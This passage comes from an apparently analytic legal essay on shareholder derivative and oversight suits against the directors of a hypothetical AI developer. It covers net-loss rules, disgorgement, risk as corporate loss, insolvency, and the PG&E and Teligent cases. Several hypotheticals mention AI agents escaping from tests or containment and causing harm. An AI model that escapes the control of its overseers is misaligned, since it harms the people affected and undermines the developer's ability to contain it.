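The proposal also conflicts with *Tooley*, under which the recovery goes to the company. A judge would need legal authority to give it to outsiders. A legislature could provide that authority, or the company could agree to a fund for them in a settlement, although the court would still have to find the settlement fair to the company.

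### Which gains count?

If a judge does apply the rule, the directors will want to deduct as much as possible. The American Law Institute limits the deduction to gains from the same transaction, but "transaction" can be read narrowly or broadly. Ryan illustrates this with the *Exxon Valdez*, the tanker that spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, by imagining a shareholder suit over $3 billion of clean-up costs and perhaps $700 million in fines. The directors could deduct only the profit on one tankerful of oil if the transaction was the voyage that ended in the spill, but they might claim years of savings if the shareholders blamed years of cost-cutting across the company.

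Shareholders therefore have a reason to describe the wrong narrowly, but this is difficult in an oversight suit because they usually try to prove bad faith by alleging that the board neglected safety for years. The longer and more widespread the neglect, the more profit the directors can connect to it.

The $7 billion in the example should be only the extra profit from releasing the system early. If the developer would otherwise have released the same system six months later with better safeguards, most of what it earned from the system did not come from the breach. Some of the early sales may have come from customers who would otherwise have waited. If they account for $5 billion of the $7 billion, the breach earned the company $2 billion, and its net loss is $8 billion instead of $3 billion. Money the developer saved by skipping safety tests would count as a gain, but profits from its other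 products would not.

A judge needs to be consistent about profits that the company has had to give back. AIG's $1.6 billion, for example, included such profits. If a regulator takes the developer's $7 billion profit, a judge can count the payment as a loss and the original profit as a gain, or leave out both. Deducting the profit while ignoring the payment would understate the company's loss, because the company no longer has that money.

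Directors may also point to gains in the share price. Uebler repeats an example about Microsoft, whose stock dropped in 1999 after a judge's findings against it in an antitrust case. On the net-loss view, shareholders who had gained when Microsoft's tactics raised the stock price should not recover for the drop that followed the findings. The directors of an AI developer could likewise say that an early release had added $30 billion to its market value. But that figure would largely reflect profits investors expected in the future, so if the disaster then ended those expectations, the company itself would have neither gained nor lost the $30 billion.

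A judge who follows the American Law Institute can also refuse the deduction. Ryan thought the deduction might be acceptable when the losses were fairly small or the violation was minor and isolated. A board that knowingly let its company break a law meant to prevent catastrophes would struggle to show either, so the directors in the example might well owe the full $10 billion.

### Taking what the directors gained

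Shareholders can avoid most of these arguments by asking for what the directors gained instead of what the company lost. Delaware has allowed this since at least 1949, when the Court of Chancery decided *Brophy v. Cities Service Co.* A director's secretary knew that the company was about to buy back stock, which would probably raise the price. He allegedly bought shares first and later sold them at a profit. The court held that the company could claim the profit without alleging that it had lost anything, because people should not make money by abusing a position of trust.

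Laster read that rule narrowly in the 2010 case about the home builder Toll Brothers. Eight of its directors had sold 14 million shares for more than $615 million while the company was predicting 20 percent growth in profits for 2006. In December 2005 the company cut its prediction to 0.5 percent. Laster allowed the suit to continue, but said such claims are normally meant to compensate the company for harm, not to strip insiders of their trading profits.

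The Delaware Supreme Court disagreed the following year, in a case brought by Primedia shareholders. It held that a court can order insiders to hand over their profits even if the company wasn't harmed (Justia, *Kahn, et al. v. Kolberg Kravis Roberts & Co., L.P., et al*). *Supreme Court Rejects the Requirement of Actual Harm in Brophy Claim* (2011) notes that the court expressly rejected that part of Laster's decision. His list of corporate losses is still useful, since the dispute was about whether harm was necessary.

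An AI executive who read a report of escaping agents and sold stock before the public heard about it would be an obvious target for this remedy. Shareholders would have to show that the information was important and secret, and was at least part of the reason for the sale. The remedy suits claims about ignored warnings better than claims that a board had no monitoring system, because directors who deliberately avoided learning about a danger had no secret information about it to trade on.

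Shareholders may also seek to recover pay, since in Shapira's account they can reclaim bonuses without proving causation. They must still prove the breach, which is why the claim for the Boeing bonuses failed in the door plug case.

These remedies are available even if the net-loss rule has reduced the damages to zero, but each person can be made to return only what they received. Outside directors of large American companies typically earn a few hundred thousand dollars a year. If ten of them each returned three years' pay at $350,000 a year, the company would recover $10.5 million. Executives make more. If five of the developer's executives had each received a $30 million bonus for the early release, the company could claim $150 million, or 1.5 percent of its $10 billion loss.

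Shapira expects plaintiffs' lawyers to prefer damages, because the potential award is larger and insurance can help pay it. Insurance for directors commonly excludes repayment of money they were not entitled to. Still, $150 million is about what the opioid companies received from their shareholders' suits, and in this case the executives would pay it themselves.

The biggest gains may not be recoverable. An early release could add billions of dollars to the value of a founder's stock, but a founder who had not sold any would have no trading profit to return.

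## Does a risk of catastrophe count as a loss before anyone is hurt?

A board may run a grave risk for years before anything goes wrong, if anything ever does. Suppose the developer worth $100 billion releases a system that each year has a 2 percent chance of causing the disaster that would cost outsiders $40 billion and the company $10 billion. Multiplying each loss by its probability gives an expected loss of $0.8 billion a year for outsiders and $0.2 billion a year for the company.

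An economist would say the risk already makes the company poorer, because a buyer who knew about it would pay less for the business. An expected loss of $200 million a year, continuing indefinitely and discounted at 10 percent, would take $2 billion off the price. The buyer would also count what the company saves by taking the risk. If leaving out safeguards saves the developer $300 million a year, the company is $100 million a year better off on average, and even a judge willing to treat risk as a loss would find no loss to the company, although outsiders face $800 million a year of expected harm.

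A derivative suit claiming the $0.2 billion as damages would ordinarily fail anyway.

### Why a judge would award nothing

The simplest reason is that the company still has its money. At the end of the year it will have lost either $10 billion or nothing, so an award of $200 million would never match its loss. In 98 years out of 100 the award would compensate the company for a loss it didn't suffer, and in the other two it would cover a fiftieth of the loss. The company probably could not sue for the rest, because a final judgment normally prevents a second suit over the same breach.

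The directors could also dispute the estimate. One expert might put the yearly chance of disaster at 0.1 percent and another at 5 percent, which would make the expected corporate loss $10 million or $500 million. The shareholder would also have to show how much of the risk a careful board would have removed. If it would have cut the chance from 2 percent to 0.5 percent, the breach accounts for $150 million of the $200 million expected yearly loss. In the OptimisCorp case, the judge awarded $1 for harm that had already happened because nobody could calculate it reliably, and the harm from an unprecedented disaster would be even harder to calculate.

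Uncertainty can't be the whole explanation, since Delaware judges regularly value businesses. When shareholders object to the price in a merger, for example, a judge may have to determine the fair value of their shares, and can take a possible future liability into account. But in that case the merger has already happened and the judge has to set a price, whereas directors may still remove an ongoing risk.

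Hindsight cuts both ways. A suit brought before any disaster would avoid the usual problem of judging a gamble after it has failed, which is a real point in its favor. But the judge would then have to replace the board's forecast with another one, about a technology the directors probably understand better. (An injunction against the dangerous conduct would not depend on measuring a loss.)

### Costs that arrive before the disaster

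A risk can cost a company money before anyone is hurt, because other people react to it. A shareholder could claim those costs without proving that the disaster would ever have happened, but would still have to prove the rest of an oversight claim, including bad faith.

Insurers react to greater risk by raising premiums. If the developer's premium goes from $20 million to $35 million after an insurer reviews its safety testing, the insurer's file should record the reason. If rivals' premiums rose by $5 million in the same year, the board's failure probably explains the other $10 million.

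A lower valuation costs the company money if it sells shares at the lower price. Suppose the developer expects $5 billion for new shares amounting to 5 percent of the company, but gets $4.5 billion after disclosing that its agents keep escaping from tests. It then has $500 million less to spend. In 2021 the Delaware Supreme Court treated a claim that a company had sold its stock too cheaply as the company's own claim. Earlier offers and investors' emails would show why the price fell. The directors would answer that, given the escapes, the shares were never worth $5 billion. The shareholder would then need evidence, perhaps from a safer rival's fundraising, of what the company would have been worth if the board had dealt with the problem.

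A lost contract is fairly easy to prove if the customer wrote that it was canceling because of a failed safety audit. The customer's records would also show whether it was about to leave anyway for a cheaper supplier.

The company's loss is easiest to measure after a near miss. Suppose an AI agent escapes and staff stop it within an hour, before it harms anyone. The developer halts training for ten days on computers that cost $15 million a day and pays investigators $20 million. It has lost $170 million, less the value of any other work the computers did and anything a careful board would have spent anyway. Boeing's door plug blowout was fairly similar, and the suit over it failed because the shareholders could not plead bad faith, not because few people were hurt.

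Insurers, investors and customers react only to risks they know about, so a board that hides a danger well protects the company from the costs of their reactions and itself from the lawsuit.

### Exposure without injury

People who have breathed or drunk a toxic chemical have a similar problem, because they may stay healthy for decades. American judges mostly refuse to compensate them for the risk itself, but some states make the polluter pay for medical monitoring, which is regular testing to catch a disease early.

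In a 1987 New Jersey case, a town's landfill had contaminated the well water of more than 300 residents. The state's supreme court refused damages for their increased risk of disease, which nobody had quantified, but upheld about $8.2 million for future medical tests. Three years earlier, a federal appeals court had used a hypothetical accident to explain why someone might owe the cost of tests without having caused an injury. If a careless motorcyclist knocks a man down and hospital tests for a head injury show that he is unhurt, the motorcyclist should still pay for the tests.

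Delaware is stricter. In 2023 its supreme court heard the case of a woman who was not ill but lived near a chemical plant that had released ethylene oxide, which can cause cancer. The court held that a higher risk of illness without physical harm is not an injury.

Courts have faced the same question about money in data breach cases. After hackers stole up to 4.2 million card numbers from the supermarket chain Hannaford, a federal appeals court ruled in 2011 that customers could claim the cost of replacement cards and identity theft insurance. Thieves had already used some of the numbers, so these were sensible precautions.

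In 2021 the US Supreme Court limited federal damages suits based only on a risk of harm. The credit bureau TransUnion had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers, but it had sent the false alerts to other businesses for only 1,853 of them. The court held that the other 6,332 could not sue for damages in federal court over the risk that TransUnion would send out their alerts later, though it said that a serious and imminent risk could justify an injunction. Federal judges now apply the ruling in data-breach cases, but it does not bind Delaware's courts.

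These decisions favor the directors on the $0.2 billion of expected loss. They favor the shareholder on the bills, because a developer that pays for an investigation after an escape is rather like the man who paid for hospital tests.

Some of the reasons for strictness don't apply to a company. Judges fear that huge numbers of healthy people will sue and use up money that sick people will need later, but a derivative suit has one plaintiff. Requiring physical harm also makes little sense for a company, which can only lose money or property. But Hannaford's customers had done nothing to cause the breach, while the developer took the risk itself and may have profited from it. Its directors could argue that investigations and repairs are a normal cost of building AI.

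### Two English suits over climate risk

No Delaware court seems to have decided whether the risk of a catastrophe can be a corporate loss in an oversight suit. English judges came close to the question in two climate change cases in 2023.

#### ClientEarth v. Shell

ClientEarth, an environmental law charity with 27 shares in Shell, sued the oil company's eleven directors in February 2023. English shareholders can bring a derivative suit for carelessness as well as bad faith, which gave ClientEarth an advantage over a Delaware plaintiff. Shell had a target of net zero emissions by 2050. ClientEarth alleged that the board had no reasonable plan for reaching it, since Shell was investing in new oil and gas projects and had no interim target for the total emissions from the fuel its customers burn. It also accused the directors of failing to prepare Shell to comply with a Dutch court order to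 cut its emissions by 45 percent by 2030.

Nearly all the losses in ClientEarth's claim lay in the future. They included falling demand for oil and gas, assets that might become worthless, more expensive financing and possible penalties. The present harms it named were damage to Shell's reputation and exposure to "significant unknown financial liability", both from the response to the Dutch order. ClientEarth asked for a declaration and an injunction but no damages. Allen & Overy's *First of its kind "derivative action" climate case* (2023) attributes this to the fact that none of the risks had yet come about. Another law firm, Penningtons Manches Cooper, suspected that the rising value of big oil companies was also a practical reason.

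In *ClientEarth v Shell Plc*, the judge (Trower, 2023) accepted that there was enough evidence that climate change posed material and foreseeable risks to Shell. But ClientEarth also had to show that the directors' response fell outside the range of reasonable responses and would harm Shell's shareholders. ClientEarth's main witness was one of its own lawyers, who said he was not an expert in climate science or oil prices. Trower found no universally accepted method for reaching Shell's targets, and thought that weighing climate risk against the company's other concerns was a job for the directors.

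The claim failed even though it did not seek damages. Trower thought an order to adopt a lawful climate strategy would be too vague to enforce. He saw no legitimate purpose in a declaration, because shareholders could express disapproval by voting, and 80 percent of the votes cast in 2022 had supported the board's progress report. He also inferred from ClientEarth's tiny shareholding that it was pursuing its own policy agenda. He refused permission for the suit to continue, and in November 2023 the Court of Appeal refused to hear an appeal, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *ClientEarth v. Shell's Board of Directors*.

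Trower did not rule out derivative suits based on future loss. A shareholder with expert evidence and a precise remedy might get further, but that evidence could be unreliable. An appeal court set aside the Dutch order's 45 percent target in November 2024, so a 2023 estimate of the liability would have valued an obligation that disappeared the next year.

#### McGaughey v. Universities Superannuation Scheme

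The other suit failed more directly on the loss requirement. Ewan McGaughey and Neil Davies, two academics, belonged to the Universities Superannuation Scheme, one of Britain's largest private pension funds. The fund's trustee is a company without shareholders. McGaughey and Davies sued the company's directors on its behalf for holding fossil fuel investments without a plan to sell them. They asked the court to declare that this breached the directors' duties and had caused the company loss or would do so.

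In 2022 the High Court refused permission. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2022), the judge was not satisfied that the company had suffered any immediate financial loss. Two barristers writing in New Law Journal (2022) noted that the claimants had not said which investments the trustee should have sold, when, or whether selling would have avoided a loss.

The Court of Appeal agreed in July 2023. It held that a derivative action must seek a remedy for loss or harm to the company, and that these claimants also needed a corresponding loss of their own, according to Linklaters' *UK Court of Appeal confirms derivative action relating to climate change*. It found no evidence that the fossil fuel investments had cost the company anything, or that the directors had acted in bad faith or for their own benefit. Members who disliked the investment policy could sue the trustee directly for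 breach of trust. The academics had also complained about the fund's rising running costs. Allard and Singh note in *A further setback for climate litigation?* that this complaint could in principle be derivative; the difference is that the fund had already spent this money.

In *Fossil fuel divestment, directors' duties, and derivative claims*, McGaughey (2025) objects that the court ignored his evidence. He cites figures showing that renewable energy had earned better returns than fossil fuels over ten years. He also points to the fund's Russian assets of about £450 million, most of which it sold or gave up after Russia invaded Ukraine. In his view, fossil fuels were already a financial danger because the Paris Agreement's limit on warming would make them nearly worthless. He adds that directors can breach some duties without causing any loss.

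His last point is correct, but two of his main examples involve directors who took business for themselves and so had profits to hand over. A board that gambles on the company's behalf may have gained nothing personally. The Russian assets are also weak evidence about climate risk, because a war destroyed their value.

A shareholder suing the directors of an AI developer could expect the same demand for details. If the board has said publicly that AI might cause a catastrophe, quoting that statement would probably not be enough, just as the risks described in Shell's annual reports were not enough for ClientEarth. She would have to name the model, the missing safeguard and the date by which the board should have acted, and then show what the delay had cost the company.

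### Boards that gamble and win

If 100 developers each ran the 2 percent risk for a year, about 98 of them would have no disaster. Their shareholders would have no loss to claim and might never learn of the danger. The other two boards could face suits for billions of dollars, although they had behaved no worse. A single developer that kept running the risk would have about an 82 percent chance of going ten years without a disaster, and many of its directors would have retired by then.

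Damages after the event therefore have to provide all the deterrence. For those damages to match the risk that all 100 boards took, the two unlucky boards would have to pay the full loss.

Luck also affects which boards end up in court. Suppose half of all developers are careful and have a 0.5 percent yearly chance of disaster, while the other half are reckless and have a 2 percent chance. One disaster in five would then happen at a careful developer. Judges therefore have good reason to demand proof of bad faith instead of inferring it from the damage. But that demand also makes it easier for a reckless board to escape liability after a disaster.

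Near misses are the main opportunity to detect a gamble before it causes harm, and the corporate-loss requirement gives directors a reason to keep them secret. Reporting a near miss may raise insurance premiums, drive away customers and put a warning in the board's minutes. Keeping it secret avoids all of that unless a disaster follows.

Before the Fukushima accident, Japan's system for governing nuclear power encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge, according to research cited by Kierans and colleagues. Tokyo Electric Power saved money by putting off protective work for almost three years after its engineers made their tsunami calculation. If the tsunami had come after the reactors closed for good, the shareholders would have had no loss to sue over.

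## What happens when the harm exceeds what the company is worth?

Shareholders have limited liability, so if a company fails, their shares may become worthless, but they don't have to pay its remaining debts. The company can pay only what it owns or can borrow. The people harmed bear any loss beyond that amount, even if a court finds the company entirely at fault.

Suppose the developer worth $100 billion causes $400 billion of harm instead of $40 billion. If every other figure in the example also grows tenfold, the developer pays out $60 billion and loses $40 billion of business value, leaving it worth nothing. Assume it has no other debts, victims receive all of the $60 billion, and they can prove legal claims worth $240 billion. The other $160 billion is harm that the law does not compensate or that nobody can prove.

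| Who bears the harm | Billion dollars |
|---|---|
| Shareholders, through the developer's payments to victims | 60 |
| Victims with valid claims, for the part left unpaid | 180 |
| Victims without valid claims | 160 |
| Total | 400 |

The shareholders also lose the $40 billion of business value. Victims with valid claims get 25 cents on the dollar, and they would get less if the developer had borrowed money. If a bank had lent it $20 billion, secured by its computers, the bank would normally collect first, leaving $40 billion for the victims, or about 17 cents on the dollar.

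If the harm had been $4 trillion, the shareholders would still have lost only $100 billion.

### When victims become creditors

A person with a valid injury claim against a company is one of its creditors, like a bank that has lent it money. While the company can pay its debts, creditors have little interest in the company's claims against its directors. Once the company can't pay its debts, any money recovered from the directors goes to creditors first. In the example, the shareholders would get nothing until the directors had paid more than $180 billion.

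Delaware law lets creditors of an insolvent company bring derivative suits because, as Holland (2007) explained in *North American Catholic Educational Programming Foundation, Inc. v. Gheewalla*, they have taken the shareholders' place as the people who benefit when the company's value rises. In that case, Clearwire had agreed to pay an educational organization and other holders of radio licenses more than $24.3 million, but the market for radio spectrum collapsed and Clearwire ran out of money. The organization sued three Clearwire directors who worked for Goldman Sachs, Clearwire's main source of funds, alleging that they had put the bank's interests first.

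The organization lost because it had sued only for itself and had given up any derivative claim. Holland held that creditors cannot sue directors directly for breaching their duties as directors, whether the company is insolvent or close to it. He reasoned that contracts, fraud law and bankruptcy law already protect creditors. He also thought that directors who owed duties to each creditor could not bargain freely with any of them on the company's behalf.

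The first reason applies better to a bank than to an accident victim. A bank can charge more interest or demand security before it lends, but a patient whose hospital loses power because of an AI agent never negotiated with the developer. Holland did not rule out direct claims under contract or tort law. A victim might therefore sue a director who personally took part in the wrongdoing, though sitting on the board of a careless company is not usually enough.

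Still, victims as a group may be better off with a derivative suit. If each could sue the directors directly, the first few to win might use up the directors' insurance. A derivative suit puts the money into the company, where the creditors, including the victims, share it.

#### When is a company insolvent?

*Quadrant Structured Products Company, Ltd. v. Vertin* (Laster, 2015) concerned Athilon, a company with about $700 million of capital that had guaranteed more than $50 billion of contracts protecting financial institutions against losses on debt. After the 2008 financial crisis, its accounts showed that it owed $513 million more than it owned. An investment firm, EBF, bought much of Athilon's debt cheaply and then all of its stock. Quadrant, another of Athilon's lenders, brought a derivative suit in 2011, alleging that the board was passing money to EBF through excessive fees and through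 interest payments that Athilon could have deferred.

By 2015 Athilon's accounts showed that it was solvent again, and the directors argued that Quadrant could no longer sue. Laster disagreed. The company has to be insolvent only on the day the creditor files the suit, and the creditor can show this in either of two ways:

- The company's debts exceed the reasonable market value of its assets.
- It cannot pay its debts as they fall due.

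The creditor does not have to show that the company has no hope of recovery.

After an AI disaster, the parties would probably disagree about the first test, because nobody would know what the victims' claims were worth. Suppose the developer's business is worth $60 billion and the victims claim $240 billion. If they have a 30 percent chance of winning, their claims could be valued at $72 billion, which makes the developer insolvent. At 20 percent, the claims are worth $48 billion and the developer is solvent, so the victims would have no right to bring a derivative suit. Athilon had a similar dispute over a possible tax bill of about $170 million, which the company removed from its accounts because it thought it would probably never have to pay.

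Once a company files for bankruptcy, a trustee or the company's own managers usually control its claims against directors. The bankruptcy plan can then transfer those claims to a trust or an administrator.

#### Gambling with the creditors' money

Quadrant had also complained that Athilon was making riskier investments. EBF would gain most if the investments succeeded, while lenders entitled to be paid before it would suffer if they failed. Laster dismissed that part of the suit in 2014 because directors of an insolvent company may take risks in good faith to increase its value, even if the risks fall unevenly on shareholders and creditors.

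An AI developer facing $240 billion in claims might rush out a new model to try to earn enough to survive. If the model failed, less money would remain for the victims, but the victims could not sue the directors just for taking that chance.

They also could not sue merely because the developer kept operating while its debts grew. Some courts had allowed claims for "deepening insolvency", but Strine rejected the idea in the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Trenwick America Litigation Trust v. Ernst & Young* (2006). Trenwick, an insurance group, had bought three other insurers and filed for bankruptcy in 2003 after claims exceeded its estimates. A trust created in the bankruptcy of its main American subsidiary sued the directors. Strine wrote that deepening insolvency made no more sense as a legal claim than "shallowing profitability" would at a healthy company. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed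 his decision in 2007 for the same reasons.

Strine also noted that the parent company's charter protected its directors from damages for carelessness, and the bankruptcy did not remove that protection. If an insolvent AI developer's charter had the usual clause of this kind, victims who sued through the company would also have to prove bad faith.

*Trenwick* also shows how a group of companies can lower the ceiling, because a solvent subsidiary's directors may run it for its parent's benefit. If a large technology company kept its AI business in a subsidiary, it could take out the profits each year, which might leave little for the victims of a later disaster. Creditors can use fraudulent transfer law to recover some payments, but generally not those the subsidiary could afford when it made them.

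### Do unpaid claims count as the company's loss?

Creditors who bring a derivative suit still have to prove what the company lost. In the example, the developer owes victims $240 billion but can pay only $60 billion. Its loss could be either of two amounts:

- $100 billion, the whole value of the company before the disaster.
- $280 billion, made up of the $240 billion it owes and the $40 billion of lost business value.

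The directors would argue for $100 billion. They could cite a passage Holland quoted from an earlier decision, explaining that directors' wrongs hurt creditors only indirectly, by reducing the value of the company that has to pay them. On this view, a company has nothing more to lose once its value reaches zero. The argument gets stronger if a bankruptcy court has canceled the unpaid debts, because the company will then never have to pay them.

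The larger figure fits the purpose of damages better because it would put the developer where it would have been without the disaster. If the directors somehow paid $280 billion, the developer would have $340 billion, enough to pay the victims' $240 billion in full and be worth $100 billion again. If they paid $100 billion, the developer would have $160 billion, so the victims would still be $80 billion short and the shareholders would have nothing.

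The smaller figure would also reward directors for running a company with few assets, since they would owe less for the same disaster. *Trenwick* doesn't rule out the larger figure, because Strine rejected deepening insolvency as a separate wrong but left ordinary breach-of-duty claims available. But Strine, Holland and Laster did not have to decide how to measure the loss when a company cannot pay the people it has injured.

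Neither figure includes the $160 billion of harm for which victims have no valid claim. Outsiders share in an insolvent company's claims only if the company already owed them something.

### PG&E and the fire victims

The clearest example of outsiders taking over a company's claims comes from California. In November 2018, the Camp Fire killed 85 people and destroyed much of the town of Paradise, the Sacramento Bee reported. Power lines owned by Pacific Gas & Electric (PG&E) started the fire. The utility filed for bankruptcy in January 2019, facing about $36 billion in claims over that fire and earlier ones in 2017, according to KQED. In December 2019, it agreed to a $13.5 billion settlement with the victims.

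PG&E set up the Fire Victim Trust in July 2020 to distribute the money. According to the trust's 2022 annual report (Fire Victim Trust, 2023), it began with about $5.4 billion in cash and $4.3 billion in PG&E stock, with more cash to follow. The victims' compensation therefore depended partly on PG&E's share price. The American Bankruptcy Institute noted that insurers and California's governments received only cash. The trust's shares were worth about $9 each at the start, and it sold almost half of them in 2022 for an average of about $13.50.

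Public agencies also wanted to be repaid for their help after the fires. FEMA, the federal emergency agency, claimed $3.9 billion but agreed in March 2020 to reduce its claim to $1 billion and to collect only after the victims had been paid in full, according to the Los Angeles Times' *PG&E strikes deal with FEMA over $3.9 billion in fire claims* (2020).

#### The suit against PG&E's former leaders

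Under its bankruptcy plan, PG&E also gave the trust its claims against its former directors and officers. In 2021 the trust sued 20 of them, alleging, as the Associated Press (2022) put it, that they had "neglected their duty to ensure the utility's equipment wouldn't kill people." Although the fire victims had gained control of the suit, the claims were still for harm to PG&E, so the victims' losses counted only to the extent that they had become PG&E's losses.

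The plan also limited the claims to the insurance available. PG&E had a $200 million policy for its leaders, according to NBC Bay Area's *$117 Million Settlement Over PG&E Corporate Mismanagement in 2017, 2018 Wildfires*, and the two sides disagreed about its limits, legal costs and who else could claim on it. They reached a settlement in principle in May 2022, shortly before trial, and the Fire Victim Trust announced the $117 million settlement that September. The trust's lead lawyer described it as one of the largest American settlements of its kind.

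The Fire Victim Trust (2023) told the bankruptcy court that lawyers' fees and other costs took about $18 million, leaving $99 million. Most of the $99 million went to federal agencies, because a court order required the trust to pay them from certain settlements. Paying off the agencies helped the victims indirectly, by freeing money from later settlements for them.

The $99 million was small compared with the victims' losses. By October 31, 2026, the Fire Victim Trust had awarded victims $19.57 billion and paid them $13.96 billion. Its final payment, made that month, brought each victim to 71.25 percent of their award. Even if victims had received the entire $99 million, it would have raised that share by only half a percentage point.

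PG&E's existing shareholders kept part of the company even though the victims never received their full awards. The plan could allow this because the victims, as a group, had voted for it. The trustee, Cathy Yanni, said that "in bankruptcy, no one gets 100%," though she understood why people had expected full payment.

The PG&E suit shows that a bankruptcy can put outsiders in charge of an oversight suit without giving them much money. An AI developer's victims could gain control of such a claim and find that its value depended mainly on an insurance policy the directors had bought years before. The suit is no guide to what Delaware judges would require, because PG&E is a California corporation and the case settled before trial.

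### Teligent

A Delaware case, *Giuliano v. Grenfell-Gardner*, shows how bankruptcy can make an oversight claim easier to bring. Teligent was a New Jersey maker of skin creams and injectable drugs. Between 2016 and 2021, the Food and Drug Administration sent it several letters about problems found in inspections. According to the case background in McCormick (2026), Teligent's board never set up a system for reporting on compliance with the agency's rules. The company filed for bankruptcy in October 2021.

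Gary Buchanan, a shareholder, first brought the case as a derivative suit. After the bankruptcy, the Court of Chancery made Teligent the plaintiff and put Alfred Giuliano, the administrator of Teligent's bankruptcy plan, in charge of the company's claims. Any money he recovers would belong to what is left of the company. Creditors normally come before shareholders in a bankruptcy, so they would be the first to benefit.

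In September 2025 McCormick allowed Giuliano's main claim to continue. According to Reed Smith, the court called the board's conduct "about as close to an utter failure" to set up a reporting system "as it gets." Claims against the chief executive and the chief scientific officer also survived (Bonadurer, 2026, *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal Of Caremark Oversight Claims In Teligent Case*). McCormick dismissed the claim that the directors had ignored red flags, because the weak reporting system suggested that they did not fully understand the agency's warnings.

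Giuliano had two advantages over an ordinary shareholder. He was suing for the company itself, so he did not have to show that asking the directors to sue would have been futile. Sidley's *A Unique Caremark Twist Amidst Bankruptcy* points out that he also had access to all of Teligent's documents, while shareholders usually struggle to get board minutes. He still has to prove bad faith, and McCormick dismissed a separate claim of carelessness.

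The case is heading toward trial. In August 2026 McCormick refused to let the defendants seek an early judgment on whether they had "utterly failed" to set up a reporting system, though they may still argue that part of the suit was filed too late.

The victims of an AI disaster that bankrupted the developer could have the same advantages. An administrator could read every incident report and every message to the board, and would have no reason to protect the old directors. A disaster that destroyed the developer might therefore make its directors easier to sue than one it survived, although the victims would probably recover a much smaller fraction of their losses.

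### The limits of any remedy

Suppose the developer's directors had $500 million of insurance and could pay another $500 million themselves. That $1 billion is far more than PG&E's insurance, but it would cover only about 0.6 percent of the $180 billion the developer still owed its victims. A rich founder might not be able to pay much more if most of that wealth is stock in the developer, because the disaster would wipe out the stock's value.

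Insurance can also cover too little or nothing at all. Legal costs often reduce the amount left for a settlement, and some policies exclude suits that a company brings against its own directors, though many make an exception for bankruptcy trustees. If a victims' trust has agreed to collect only from insurance, as PG&E's did, whether it recovers anything may depend on such details.

#### Government rescues

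A government may step in before a company fails, as Japan's did for Tokyo Electric Power. After PG&E's bankruptcy, California set up a fund to help its three large utilities pay for future wildfires. The state lent the fund $2 billion to start. By June 2025 the utilities and their customers had put in about $13.5 billion, according to the California Wildfire Fund (2025). PG&E tells investors that it may be able to draw on the fund if its liability for fires in a year exceeds $1 billion.

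A government rescue changes who bears the loss and can change what a derivative suit is worth. If a government lent the AI developer $180 billion to pay its victims, the developer would still owe the money, and its loss would be as large as before. If the government instead gave the victims that money and sought no repayment, the directors could argue that the developer had lost that much less. Taxpayers would then bear the cost, but paying for the rescue would not in itself entitle them to bring a derivative suit.

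The government could instead pay the victims and take over their claims. It would then become the developer's largest creditor and might control the suit against the directors. If it paid only part of what the victims were owed, it could compete with them for whatever the developer had left, as FEMA did in California.

#### When nobody is left to pay

All of this assumes that courts still work and money still has value. PG&E's victims lost their homes, but judges, banks and insurers elsewhere kept operating, and investors were willing to buy the trust's shares. An AI catastrophe that shut down payment systems and power grids across a continent could bankrupt insurers along with the developer, and nobody might be willing to buy the developer's computers or stock.

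If a catastrophe killed most people or destroyed the legal system, nobody would be left to bring a suit or enforce a judgment. The corporate-loss requirement would then make no difference, because victims would recover nothing even under a rule that counted all their losses.

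## How far does the requirement weaken deterrence, and what changes have been proposed?

A board that thought only of its own money could estimate its expected yearly payment by multiplying the yearly chance of a disaster, the chance that a shareholder suit over it succeeds or settles, and the sum the suit recovers. The developer whose system has a 2 percent yearly chance of costing outsiders $40 billion can serve as an example. If a suit after the disaster would have a 20 percent chance of recovering $250 million, the board's expected payment is 0.02 × 0.2 × $250 million, or $1 million a year. The expected harm to outsiders is $800 million a year.

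The $250 million is generous, since it slightly exceeds Boeing's $237.5 million, which Cooley's *Delaware Chancery Reaffirms Challenges In Pleading a Caremark Case* describes as Delaware's largest oversight settlement. The 20 percent is a guess. Richards, Layton & Finger's *Three Lessons From Three Years of Post-‘Marchand’ Caselaw* reports that in the three years or so after the 2019 Blue Bell ruling, Delaware courts refused to dismiss oversight claims in four of nine opinions. That was an unusually good period for shareholders, and claims that survive dismissal can still fail. Even if every surviving claim had led to a payment, a 44 percent chance would raise the board's expected payment only to $2.2 million.

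A total of $1 million a year comes to $100,000 for each of ten directors. Directors earning perhaps $350,000 for the job would notice that amount if they paid it themselves, but insurers usually pay, and the company buys the insurance.

### What the requirement changes

The corporate-loss requirement mainly limits how much a suit can recover. Without it, a suit over this disaster could seek $40 billion instead of $10 billion. The table shows that the larger claim makes little difference unless directors can pay.

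| Harm that counts | What directors can pay | Sum recovered | Expected payment per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's loss | $250 million | $250 million | $1 million |
| Outsiders' harm | $250 million | $250 million | $1 million |
| The company's loss | Everything | $10 billion | $40 million |
| Outsiders' harm | Everything | $40 billion | $160 million |

Abolishing the requirement would change nothing for a disaster this size, because the directors' money and insurance would run out long before either limit. Even directors with unlimited wealth would expect to pay only a fifth of the harm, because four suits in five would fail.

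The requirement matters more when the company loses nothing from the harm it causes, as in the earlier example of a chatbot that cost its users $4 billion and its developer nothing. Counting the users' harm would raise the possible recovery from zero to whatever the directors could afford. So the requirement weakens deterrence most where regulators and victims are also least likely to act.

It also reflects a larger problem with the incentives of a loyal board. Suppose safeguards costing $300 million a year would cut the chance of disaster from 2 percent to 0.5 percent. They would spare outsiders an expected $600 million a year, but save the company only $150 million. A board that cares only about the company's value should refuse to buy them, and the prospect of an oversight suit adds just $750,000 a year to the case for buying. (A duty to diversified investors would only partly correct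 this.)

### What a suit costs besides money

Directors also dislike being questioned in public. Meta's trial was supposed to last eight days, with Mark Zuckerberg, Sheryl Sandberg and the investors Marc Andreessen and Peter Thiel among the expected witnesses, according to Bloomberg Law. The settlement meant they didn't have to testify. Blue Bell's directors, without insurance to fund a settlement, spent days on the witness stand, and the public heard testimony that their former chief executive had stopped listeria testing.

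Shapira considers this exposure one of the main benefits of oversight suits. After a scandal, outsiders often can't tell whether a company made one mistake or has a rotten culture, and the company's publicists promote its own account. Internal documents and a judge's opinion give customers and investors better information. The judges in the opioid cases, for instance, repeatedly noted that other distributors had done much better than Walmart and AmerisourceBergen at spotting suspicious orders. Judges also hold missing records against directors early in a case, which encourages boards to keep records that later help prosecutors work out who knew what.

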